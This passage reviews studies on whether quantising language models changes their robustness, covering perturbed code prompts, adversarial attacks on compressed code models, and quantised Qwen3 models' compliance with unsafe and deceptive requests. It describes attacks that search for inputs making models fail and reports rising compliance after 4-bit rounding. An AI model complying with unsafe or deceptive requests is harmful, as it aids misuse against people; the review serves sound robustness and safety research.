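*Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rounding makes language models worse at writing code when someone alters the request. The study used twelve models from four families, with 350 million to 33 billion weights, and rounded the weights to 4 or 8 bits. The attacks capitalised random letters, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the request into German and back.

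The score is the original model's loss of accuracy under attack divided by the rounded model's loss, so a score above 1 means that the rounded model held up better. The rounded model did better in 65 of 126 cases (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), a gap that could easily arise by chance. (The paper's conclusion gives 59.72% instead of 51.59%, without explaining the difference.) Some of the extreme scores also rest on very few failures. One test set has only 164 problems, and a score of 6 can mean that the attack made the original model fail on six more problems and the rounded model on one more.

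Model size had a clearer influence than the number of bits. Models with 1 to 3 billion weights generally became more robust after rounding, while those above 7 billion tended to be more robust in their original form. In the LLaMA family, the rounded version did better in eight of twelve tests at 1 billion weights, three at 3 billion and none at 8 billion. This is the opposite of what the compensation argument implies, since a larger model should have more capacity to spare. But the scores compare each model only with its own rounded version, so they cannot show whether a large rounded model is more robust than a small unrounded one that uses the same memory.

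Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the weights, and the rounded models usually withstood more of it. But the noise may have missed much of the rounded models, because they added it only to parameters that training can adjust by gradients, and the software library they used normally excludes rounded weights from these.

None of the changes to the requests was chosen to make a particular model fail. Awal, Rochan and Roy (*Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) used attacks that search for changes that do, such as renaming variables in a program without altering what it does. They compressed three small code models by rounding, by removing weights, or by training a smaller model to imitate the original. All three methods barely changed accuracy on unaltered programs but significantly reduced robustness, and imitation reduced it the most. One of the models, CodeBERT,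 has 125 million weights, so the gain that Fang and colleagues saw in small models does not seem to extend to stronger attacks.

### Size and precision varied together

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath varied both model size and precision in *Jagged Robustness* (November 2026). They rounded two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and gave them requests that a safe model should refuse. AWQ is a rounding method, usually used at four bits, that limits the error in the most important weights. The table shows how often each model complied, as judged by another language model, and how many of the smaller model's answers were incoherent. An answer counted as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

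| Format | 1.7 billion, complied | 1.7 billion, repetitive | 4 billion, complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 56.7% | 3.1% | 14.7% |
| 8 bits | 59.8% | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 60.2% | 7.6% | 11.0% |
| Plain 4 bits | 77.6% | 42.0% | 19.0% |

Plain 4-bit rounding raised compliance by 20.9 points in the smaller model and 4.3 in the larger one. Much of that difference may come from the smaller model breaking down, so it may not show that extra weights make up for lost bits. After rounding, 77.6% of the smaller model's answers were judged compliant and 42.0% were repetitive, so at least 19.6% were both. Repetitive answers could therefore account for nearly all of the 20.9-point increase. The same rounding cut the model's score on a programming test from 41.5% to 9.2%. With AWQ, its compliance rose by only 3.6 points, so the rounding method mattered a great deal.

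The larger model's increase of 4.3 points is 13 answers out of 300, which could be chance. But its extra weights did not keep it from complying with deceptive requests more often at 4 bits. Its compliance rate on a test of such requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, although its score for following ordinary instructions fell by only one point.

The same results allow a rough comparison by memory, which Agnihotri and colleagues do not make. The larger model's weights take up about 2 GB at 4 bits, while the smaller model's take up about 3.4 GB at 16 bits. The larger model complied with 19.0% of the unsafe requests and the smaller one with 56.7%, so more weights at lower precision were the better use of memory. But with only two models, the difference could come from how each was trained to refuse. These were also direct requests, with no attacker searching for wording that works.
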